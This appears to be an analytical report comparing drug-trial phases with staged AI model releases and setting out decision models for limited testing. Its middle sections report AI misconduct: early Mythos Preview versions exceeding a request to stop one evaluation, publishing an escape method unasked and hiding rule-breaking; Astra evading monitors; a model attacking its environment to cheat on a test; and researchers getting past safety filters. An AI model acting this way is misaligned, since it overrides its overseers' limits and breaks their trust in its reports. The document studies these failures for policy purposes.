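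The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out that the trial had no placebo group to settle the question. The explanation was unlikely from the start, because naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. Scientists urged the FDA to ask for further safety trials, but the agency only required Merck to add precautions to the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002.

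The harm finally emerged in a placebo-controlled trial that Merck had designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (1.50 per 100 patient-years), compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo (0.78 per 100 patient-years). The trial's safety monitoring board recommended halting it, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. By then, 84 million people had taken the drug and 2 million were still taking it, according to Merck figures reported by Connecticut Public (2004).

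Bresalier and colleagues found similar event rates in the two groups for the first 18 months. But *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), a longer follow-up, reported that the relative risk did not change much over time and that the data were compatible with an early increase. The harm may therefore have begun soon after patients started the drug, and most of the delay in detecting it may have been the time needed to collect enough cases. If so, a larger trial could have found it sooner. At the rates Bresalier and colleagues reported, the formula above gives about 3,400 people per group for a one-year trial. Their trial had fewer than 1,300 per group, so it needed longer.

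*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used a Californian health insurer's medical records from 1999 to 2001, which included 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib, a similar drug, and about 3.6 times as high at doses above 25 mg a day, though the high-dose estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.1). Naproxen users had no lower risk than people who had stopped taking this type of painkiller, which undermined the explanation that naproxen had protected patients' hearts in VIGOR.

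### Reporting and withdrawal after approval

Phase IV includes trials that the regulator requires after approval, but most early warnings come from reports by doctors and patients. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious reaction not mentioned on its drug's label must normally tell the FDA within 15 days.

Such reports are good at revealing unusual events, such as sudden liver failure in healthy young people, but not an increase in a common one, because a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

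Researchers tested whether British medical records could have revealed rofecoxib's harm earlier. One method compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their own use in earlier periods. It detected a higher risk using only the first two years of data, to May 2001, more than three years before the drug was withdrawn. A second method, which compared patients who had one of these events with similar people who had not, needed three years of data.

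These results are encouraging, but they probably make the methods look better than they are, because the researchers already knew which harm to look for. Rofecoxib was also new, so patients may have been more likely to take it in later periods because its use was growing. This would have inflated the first method's estimate of the risk, which was nearly fourfold after two years but less than twofold over the whole period.

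Moslemzadeh and colleagues also suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes worldwide. They applied the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million or so users. This estimate is probably too high, since many users would have taken the drug for much less time than the trial's patients.

About 4% of new drugs leave the market because of serious harms that earlier trials missed. Regulators can also add warnings or restrict who may take a drug, which is useful when the evidence is incomplete. Rofecoxib stayed on the market for 29 months after its label warning.

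### Choosing a dose below the maximum

A drug can also reach the market at too high a dose. Cancer investigators traditionally took the maximum tolerated dose from Phase I, or a dose close to it, into larger trials. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that this approach suited older chemotherapy, because a higher dose usually worked better and patients with few alternatives would accept severe side effects.

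Many newer cancer drugs act on one molecule in cancer cells. Once a dose blocks nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose adds side effects but little benefit. Patients may take these drugs for years, so even mild diarrhoea can make them stop if it is constant. A trial that counts only severe side effects in the first month would miss this.

In 2021 the FDA launched *Project Optimus* to change how companies choose cancer doses. The agency now recommends that they compare several doses in a randomised trial before approval, since such trials are harder to complete once doctors can prescribe the drug. Fewer than 20% of early cancer trial protocols included plans to optimise the dose in 2021, but a majority did by 2024, according to *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*.

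Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib is the best-known case. *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development* reports that the drug's Phase I trial tested doses from 180 to 960 mg a day and found no dose-limiting toxicity. Amgen took the highest dose forward, although 180 mg and 960 mg produce similar levels in the blood because the body absorbs so little of the extra drug. The FDA approved 960 mg in 2021 but required Amgen to compare it with a lower dose.

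The results below come from Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues (2024), in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*, except those on severe side effects, which come from Levêque (2025), in *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents*.

| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 104 | 105 |
| Tumour responded to treatment | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median time without the cancer worsening | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
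| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe side effects | 35.6% | 19.3% |

Amgen (2023) announced that the FDA considered the requirement fulfilled and that the dose would stay at 960 mg. Levêque finds this hard to understand, and the results mostly support him. The higher dose raised the rate of severe side effects by 16 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 4 to 28. It raised the response rate by 8 points, but with a range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 20. A patient might reasonably take the higher dose in the hope of that gain, but the evidence for extra harm is stronger than for extra benefit.

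An AI developer that releases the most capable model its safety tests allow is like a drug developer that carries the maximum tolerated dose into larger trials. Suppose a small model sorts 96% of a company's customer emails correctly and a frontier model sorts 97%, but the frontier model can also write software that breaks into computers. By choosing the frontier model, the company would gain one percentage point of accuracy and a dangerous ability it doesn't need. It could easily measure the difference in accuracy by assigning emails to the two models at random.

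The smaller model isn't always the safer choice. If its extra mistakes include ignoring emails from suicidal customers, the frontier model may be worth the risk, so the company should compare the models' serious errors as well as their average performance. The comparison is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single job. Its developer could use a weaker model for most requests and send only the difficult ones to the strongest.

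### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint. An AI tool might find more cancers on scans without helping patients, for example if the extra cancers would never have made them ill.

Medical AI has reached the market largely without trials that measure patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials, and three to studies of outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital.

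This count may miss some trials whose records didn't name the device. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the endpoint, and accuracy may be enough for software that only measures the size of an organ. But probably more than three devices need evidence beyond accuracy.

Safety tests are surrogates too. A developer may train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests and then release it, much as the CAST investigators continued only with patients whose extra heartbeats had stopped. CAST also gives reason for caution about using minor incidents to predict serious ones. A developer that tracks blocked actions should compare several models to check whether those with more blocked actions cause more harm. Serious incidents are rare, so this evidence will accumulate slowly.

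AI developers can recruit large randomized trials more easily than drug companies can. A company with 100 million users could randomly give the old model to 23,500 of them and the new one to another 23,500, enough to detect a doubling in the rate of a harm from 0.1% to 0.2%. Observing the harm would be harder, because it may happen weeks later and outside the company's service. The trial would also miss harm to bystanders, who could be in either group or neither.

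The FDA can grant accelerated approval on the basis of a surrogate such as tumour response, but the company must then confirm the benefit. Sotorasib was approved this way. In the confirmatory trial, sotorasib delayed the worsening of cancer by about a month compared with an older drug but did not improve survival. The FDA refused full approval in December 2023 and required another study by February 2028. The leukaemia drug ibrutinib lost its accelerated US approvals for two types of lymphoma in 2023, after its confirmatory trials failed.

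An AI developer could accept a similar condition, releasing a model on the basis of its benchmark scores and agreeing to provide evidence about outcomes by a deadline. But developers replace frontier models so quickly that most would be obsolete before the deadline. It would make more sense to attach the condition to a use, such as advising on which emergency patients to see first, and apply it to each successive model used for it.

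### Phased trials of hospital AI

*Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the four phases of drug testing for hospitals that want to introduce AI. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the scheme and gives one or two examples for each phase.

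| Phase | What the hospital does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Tests the tool on old records, or on new ones without showing anyone the results | A language model searches past notes for patients who could join a clinical trial |
| 2. Efficacy | Runs the tool on live data, with little or no effect on care | A model predicts which emergency patients will need admission, but staff can't see the predictions |
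| 3. Effectiveness | Uses the tool in several clinics and compares it with current practice | Software at Stanford and Mass General Brigham drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients |
| 4. Monitoring | Tracks errors and bias, and adjusts or removes the tool | A Vanderbilt programme reviews computer alerts to make them more useful |

A hospital can check thousands of a model's hidden predictions against what happened to patients before anyone relies on them. This is an advantage over drug testing, where investigators can't learn how a drug acts in a patient without giving it to the patient. But hidden predictions don't show how staff would respond to them. If nurses would come to trust the model and stop checking patients themselves, the hospital will discover this only in Phase 3.

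The examples come from different tools, so they don't show that any one tool has passed through all four phases. The scheme calls for measuring health outcomes in Phase 3, but the note-drafting pilots measured note quality and doctors' burnout. Those measures are worthwhile for software meant to save doctors time, but they would not be enough for software that recommends treatment.

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) made a similar proposal for phased research on medical AI in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* describes another scheme, in which testing moves from old records to a silent trial, then a pilot, then a large trial. Lunde's count suggests that few developers have completed such a sequence. In the United States, developers often don't have to, because hospitals don't need FDA certification to use AI they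 have built themselves.

### Whether a release can be reversed

Merck's withdrawal of rofecoxib protected the 2 million people still taking it, but another 82 million had already used it. The higher risk may have lasted for another year after people stopped taking the drug, though the increase in that year was not statistically significant. Patients also lost a painkiller that many found useful, and had to ask their doctors for an alternative.

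The developer of a hosted AI model can switch it off for everyone at once, whereas patients may keep old pills after a drug is withdrawn. The developer can also respond in smaller steps by removing a permission, tightening a filter or going back to the previous model. Customers will resist a shutdown if their own software depends on the new model, so the developer should keep the old one running and make sure customers can return to it.

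| Product | What withdrawal stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | New sales and most further use | Existing injuries and some future risk |
| Hosted AI model | All use on the developer's servers | Leaked files, faulty code and knowledge that users gained |
| AI model with released weights | Downloads from the developer | Every existing copy, and all the harms that a hosted model can leave behind |

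Switching off a hosted model does not undo what it has already done. If the model has written flawed software for 500 companies, each company still has to find and fix the flaws. The developer can keep records of the model's work so that it knows whom to warn, though customers may object on privacy grounds. If the model has taught someone how to make a dangerous virus, the developer cannot remove that knowledge. Switching the model off quickly only limits how many other people learn it.

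Publishing a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, is close to permanent, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence that the model is safe before publishing its weights than before opening a hosted service to the same number of people. That evidence should come from tests with the safeguards removed.

The developer can gather some of it by first running the model as a hosted service for several months. This works only if the weights don't leak in the meantime, as Stable Diffusion's did.

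## AI releases from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, judged as trials

One can judge an AI release as a trial by asking what the developer increased, who received the model first, how long the developer monitored it, what the developer measured, what would have stopped the release and who decided. Five releases by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that developers have become fairly careful about who gets a powerful model first, but seldom commit to a result that would make them stop.

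### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), in February 2019. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Each was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the size of the last, and the multiple shrank each time, much as proportional dose increases do in a modified Fibonacci sequence.

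OpenAI used the waits between releases to let others prepare. In May it published text generated by all four versions, including the two it was still holding back. Researchers could use it to study bias and to train software that recognises machine-generated text, without access to the larger models.

OpenAI released each version to everyone at once, with no small first cohort, and could not recall it. It also made each decision itself.

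### Claude Mythos Preview: one model, a few organisations

Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, the most cautious of the five releases, and gave the full model to a small group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, attributes this decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let attackers into software. It adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction.

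*Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a test in which Anthropic's previous best model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Willison thought the caution about releasing the model was justified, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. He had traced one reported flaw to 27-year-old code in the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers had fixed it two weeks earlier.

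The first users were 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as defensive. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days, but set no date or test result for letting more people in. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200.

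Anthropic mostly measured how much the model helped. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 1,587 were real. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

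### Fable 5: general release and an 18-day halt

In its May and June posts, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It released one to the public on 9 June, a week after the second post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two configurations of the new model with the same weights. Anthropic gave trusted partners Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, and released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that pass requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model.

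The new model was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so the main change was the growth in access from about 200 organisations to hundreds of millions of people. The Glasswing partners had used a similar model without the new filters, so their experience could not show whether the filters would work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, two governments and several private organisations had also spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filters. Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. In April the company had also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, which is sensible because a failure there does less damage.

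On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. It later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the halt to one new filter, aimed at the Amazon researchers' technique.

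The halt showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, even when a very large number of people have access to it. It did not follow a stopping rule, because nobody had agreed beforehand what sort of bypass would justify a halt. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow bypasses. If both sides had agreed to halt only for a bypass that produced attacks older public models could not, they could have argued about one test result instead of the whole release.

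### GPT-5.5-Cyber: more permission, similar ability

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April 2026 and began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company had trained the second model mainly to refuse less often. It was not meant to be much better at hacking.

OpenAI set three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses. With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, GPT-5.5 writes the code but will not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both, and OpenAI initially offered it only to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

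This is the cleanest experiment of the five because OpenAI raised permissions while keeping capability about the same. If a problem had appeared only among users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the likely causes would have been the extra permissions or the kind of work those users did. OpenAI expected to widen access as its identity checks and monitoring improved, but did not specify how good they had to be.

### GPT-6 Astra: a month of delay, then days between steps

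On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. A model gets this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI expanded its safety testing while restricting internal work on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it.

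The delay produced better safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once in eight tries. OpenAI also has filters and monitoring to back up those refusals.

OpenAI also used the Hugging Face hack to build a test that let a model cheat on a very hard task by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after launch, OpenAI corrected its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the test related to Astra's training and to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

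OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in one respect, being less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. A drug that seemed to cause fewer side effects but made blood tests less reliable would pose a similar problem, because investigators would have less reason to trust that side effects had fallen.

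OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that a limited set of organisations received it first, with paying users and software developers to follow "in the coming days". By the next week, Astra was available in OpenAI's main work products, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. The company limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and other defenders were to get them next.

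The access steps continued after release. On 29 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The company was extending how long the model could work on its own, which is one of the better measures of dose.

### The five releases compared

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
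| What rose most | Model size | Capability | Access | Permissions | Capability |
| First outside users | Everyone | About 50 organisations | Everyone | Vetted defenders | Selected organisations |
| Wait before next step | About 3 months | 8 weeks | No narrower stage | No date set | Days |
| Main measurements | Bias, detection of AI text | Flaws found and patched | Attempts to bypass filters | Partner feedback | Hacking ability, misuse, unauthorised actions |
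| Condition for going on | None stated | Stronger safeguards | Not applicable | Better checks and monitoring | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, then the US government | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Three of the releases began with something like a cohort, but they lacked dose escalation's link between the cohort's results and the next decision. OpenAI announced Astra's wider release on the same day as the limited one, before the first organisations could have reported much. It could still have stopped if something had gone badly wrong, but it had in effect scheduled the wider release in advance.

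The conditions in the table concern the developer's safeguards, not what happened to the first users. Such conditions suit catastrophic risks, but a developer could also count milder harms during a preview, such as deleted files or unauthorised purchases, and halt the release if they exceeded a stated rate. None of the launch announcements included such a rate.

### Time for defenders and tests of safety

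A developer may restrict access to a model to give defenders time to fix software before attackers get similar tools, or to find out whether the model is safe. A single preview is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

| | To let defenders patch | To learn whether the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People who maintain important software | A sample of future users, including careless ones |
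| What to count | Flaws found, patched and removed from users' computers | Harmful actions and bypassed safeguards per task |
| When to widen access | When most users have the patches | When enough use has produced few enough harms |

Glasswing was designed for defence, and its results should be judged as such. According to Anthropic's May update, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and security researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it. If a partner found and reported a flaw on its first day, the details would therefore have been published about 59 days later.

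The original partners had 63 days before Fable 5 came out, which is just enough by this measure. The 150 organisations added in June had a week at most. The head start was also shorter than it looks, because GPT-5.5 reached the public about two weeks after Glasswing began. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

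Astra's first users had even less time. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the initial limit as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities, but it lasted only a few days, which is too short to patch most of them. The public versions of Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Astra all had safeguards against hacking, so defenders kept some of their advantage after release. Still, the head start matters most if those safeguards fail, and it will help then only if businesses have already installed the patches.

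A developer can learn little from this about safety in ordinary use. Glasswing's partners were vetted security teams allowed to use the model for one purpose, and the May update does not include a rate of harmful actions by the model. Mythos 5 later broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and developers could not have predicted that from a count of patched flaws.

A preview meant to test safety would select users differently, by choosing them at random. Suppose a company with 200 million users gives a new model, with its public safeguards, to a random 1% of them for a month. If one user in 100,000 is a serious attacker, the preview would include about 20 attackers and a full release about 2,000. The company would learn how well its filters work against real attackers while giving a hundredth as many of them access to the model. Random selection would be a bad idea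 for a version without safeguards, because even 20 attackers could be too many.

### Use inside the company

A staged release usually starts when the first outside user gets access, but a model can do harm before then. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role in the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI has since deactivated it.

Internal versions may also have weaker protection than public ones. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the hack. It had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some tests and training runs went unmonitored even though their models could use tools.

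Anthropic's internal release of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of staging inside a company. Anthropic delayed wide staff use of the model as a coding agent for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The group ran about a dozen sets of checks, replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and wide internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

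The worst behaviour appeared afterwards. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Another version escaped a restricted test computer, as instructed, but then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In rare cases the model broke a rule and tried to hide it.

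A longer review would have helped only to a limited extent. Through monitoring, Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. At a rate of one in a million, a review of 10,000 sessions would have had about a 1% chance of including a case. Anthropic also found that its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of the whole staff's work.

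Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response, and saw no clear cover-ups in the final version. Internal use therefore worked as an early trial, though a fairly risky one, since Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it deployed them.

OpenAI used a similar process for Astra. It required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, restricted it at first, and then let more staff use it as a coding agent. OpenAI based its customer monitoring on the system it had built for staff. Staged access should therefore start with the developer's own staff, with separate steps for giving the model internet access, passwords and permission to change shared systems.

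### Whether small advances need staging

Stein-Perlman objected that most releases advance the frontier too little to need staging, but he wrote this before any model had shown clear warning signs of dangerous capabilities. He thought staging would be unnecessary if a developer could reliably detect dangerous abilities, keep a safety margin, resist jailbreaks and monitor for misuse. He doubted that any laboratory did all of this well, and he expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable a catastrophe.

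His own tentative proposal was to release a frontier model at first without letting customers fine-tune (retrain) it, and without powerful "scaffolding", the software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. A commenter objected that customers usually build their own scaffolding. Others replied that a developer can keep its best scaffolding to itself for a while, and can make some kinds impractical by limiting how fast customers can use the model and monitoring their use.

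Another reply was that a small advance in ability is reassuring only if the model has no new weaknesses that slightly wider testing would reveal. Fable 5 supports this. Anthropic measured it as only slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but its filters were new and it had a huge number of users. Amazon's researchers soon found a way past those filters, despite thousands of hours of earlier testing.

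The objection is stronger when a rival's model is already available. Once the public had GPT-5.5, limiting Mythos Preview to 50 organisations could prevent only the attacks that needed its extra ability or looser safeguards. This is a reason for developers to coordinate their release steps, but it does not show that a model so far ahead of its predecessor should have gone to everyone on the first day. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor produced two.

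### What gradual release has taught developers

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", in which a company releases models gradually and learns from how people use them. It argued that GPT-5.5-Cyber would let a small group of partners try riskier work under close monitoring and show where the safeguards needed to change. The general argument is plausible, because real users bring tasks, mistakes and tricks that laboratory testing would miss.

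The strongest evidence for it comes from Mythos Preview, where ordinary work revealed behaviour that planned tests had missed. But the users were Anthropic's own employees, so this supports monitored use at a realistic scale and does not show that the public has to take part.

Fable 5 provides weaker evidence that some lessons require wide use. The bypass came to light within days of general release, but researchers found it, not ordinary customers, and Amazon's cloud business was already a Glasswing partner. A two-week preview for the existing partners, with a reward for getting past the model's filters, might have exposed the same weakness without an 18-day shutdown for everyone else.

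OpenAI reported that early testers of GPT-5.5-Cyber had used the model to confirm serious vulnerabilities, which is evidence that it is useful to defenders, and promised technical details later. The lessons OpenAI described at Astra's launch came from internal use and the Hugging Face hack, not from the first outside organisations to get access.

A developer could test the argument for gradual release directly. Before each access step, it would write down which problems it expected and how often. Afterwards it would publish the problems it had not predicted, with the date, the kind of user who found each one and what the developer changed in response. If previews kept finding serious problems that internal use had missed, that would justify longer waits. If they found almost nothing over several releases, the developer would have to work out whether its models were safe or its previews included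 the wrong people.

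## When a limited test is worth its delay

Testing a product on a few people first delays it for everyone else. If the product is good, those people go without its benefits in the meantime, and if it is a drug, some may die. A test is worth running only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes.

### The two mistakes in drug approval

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does not work, or by rejecting or delaying one that does. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, two more years of trials would mean 10,000 deaths it could have prevented. Regulators probably get more blame for approving drugs too early than too late. Researchers could estimate how many people the painkiller rofecoxib had harmed, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a good drug was delayed.

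For a trial of a given size, a stricter significance threshold means approving fewer useless drugs but also rejecting more good ones. Under the usual 5% test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the placebo and a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse, so 2.5% of useless drugs are approved.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses US data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. It then calculates the false-positive rate that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in the analysis, the best rate is 27.9%, about 11 times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best rate is below 2.5%.

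An invented example makes these figures look less strange. Suppose a trial gives a good drug a 90% chance of passing at the 2.5% threshold. Loosening the threshold to 27.9% raises that chance to 99.6%. For every 100 good drugs and 100 useless ones tested, the regulator would approve about ten more good drugs and 25 more useless ones. The stricter threshold is best if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The looser one is best if rejecting a good drug does about 29 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is plausible when the patients will otherwise soon die.

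A loose threshold may also change which drugs companies submit. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that it could draw unpromising drugs into trials, and proposes this threshold instead:

threshold = C ÷ 4R

A company will pay for a trial only if it thinks the drug's chance of approval is at least C ÷ R, where C is the cost of the trial and R is the company's revenue if the drug is approved. A useless drug's chance of approval is a quarter of C ÷ R, so if companies judge their drugs accurately, at most 25% of approved drugs will be useless.

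For a $50 million trial and $1 billion in revenue, the formula gives 1.25%. At Montazerhodjat and Lo's threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, a company could spend the same $50 million on a drug it knew to be useless and expect $279 million in return. Their threshold is therefore a good guide only if the regulator has some other way to keep useless drugs out.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being harmful. Releasing it to everyone is worth +1 if it is safe and −20 if it is harmful. The expected value of releasing it now is:

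0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

Never releasing it is worth 0, so a developer with only these two options should cancel the system.

The developer could instead test the system on 1% of users. In this example, the test catches 80% of harmful systems and never stops a safe one. It also delays the full release, which reduces both the benefits and the harms of that release by 5%, because people will use the system for less time before something replaces it.

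| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then released | 90% | 0.01 + 0.95 | +0.864 |
| Harmful, and the test catches it | 8% | −0.2 | −0.016 |
| Harmful, and the test misses it | 2% | −0.2 − 19 | −0.384 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.464 |

Testing first is worth about +0.46, so a system that was not worth releasing untested becomes worth having.

The test remains the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 0.25% and 19%. Below that range, the loss from delay is greater than the harm the test prevents. Above it, the test would miss so many harmful systems that the developer should cancel the release. At the original 10% chance of harm, the test must catch at least 56% of harmful systems to be better than cancelling.

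False alarms matter less here. If the test wrongly stopped one safe system in ten, testing first would still be worth +0.38.

### When the test can cause the full harm

The example assumes that a harmful system does 1% of the damage when 1% of users have it. This is reasonable for a drug that damages the liver, but wrong for an AI system that could help a single tester start an epidemic or could copy itself onto outside computers.

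Let r be the probability that a harmful system causes the full loss of 20 during the test. Without such a disaster, a harmful system costs an average of 4, because the test usually catches it. The value of testing first becomes:

0.464 − 0.1 × (20 − 4) × r = 0.464 − 1.6r

| Chance that a harmful system causes the full loss during the test (r) | Value of testing first |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.46 |
| 10% | +0.30 |
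| 29% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.34 |
| 100% | −1.14 |

When r reaches about 29%, cancelling the system is as good for the developer as testing it. When r is 100%, testing is slightly worse than releasing the system immediately, because the harm is the same and the benefits come later.

A limited test therefore helps only if it also limits the harm. Cutting the test from 1% of users to 0.1% would barely change these results if one user is enough to cause the disaster. The developer would do better to lower r, for example by disconnecting the system from the internet or removing its knowledge of dangerous viruses. The developer should also keep the weights private so that it can end the test.

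### What the economic models assume

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a similar policy from a formal two-period model. In the first period, a developer either releases an AI system to everyone or tests it on some users. In the second, the developer uses what it has learned to decide on full release. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and it does not bear all the harm its system does to others.

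A larger test is more likely to provide information, but with diminishing returns. The model gives the probability of learning something as:

(number of testers ÷ κ)^α

Here κ is the number of testers that guarantees learning something, and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, the first 100 testers give a 10% chance of learning something. Going from 2,400 testers to 2,500 adds only about one percentage point.

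Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxing a company for the harm it does to others, as economists often recommend, fails when the regulator can't observe what developers believe. Suppose a system would earn $1 billion and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it causes $20 billion of damage. A tax equal to any damage should deter the release, since the expected tax is $2 billion. But a developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $200 million and goes ahead. Raising the tax tenfold to stop that developer would also deter more realistic developers from releasing worthwhile products.

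Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator directly decide whether to allow immediate release or first require a test on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator would use the results to permit wider release or withdraw the system. It would not need to know what the developer believed. They cite Project Glasswing as a real case of such testing, although its main purpose was to give defenders a head start.

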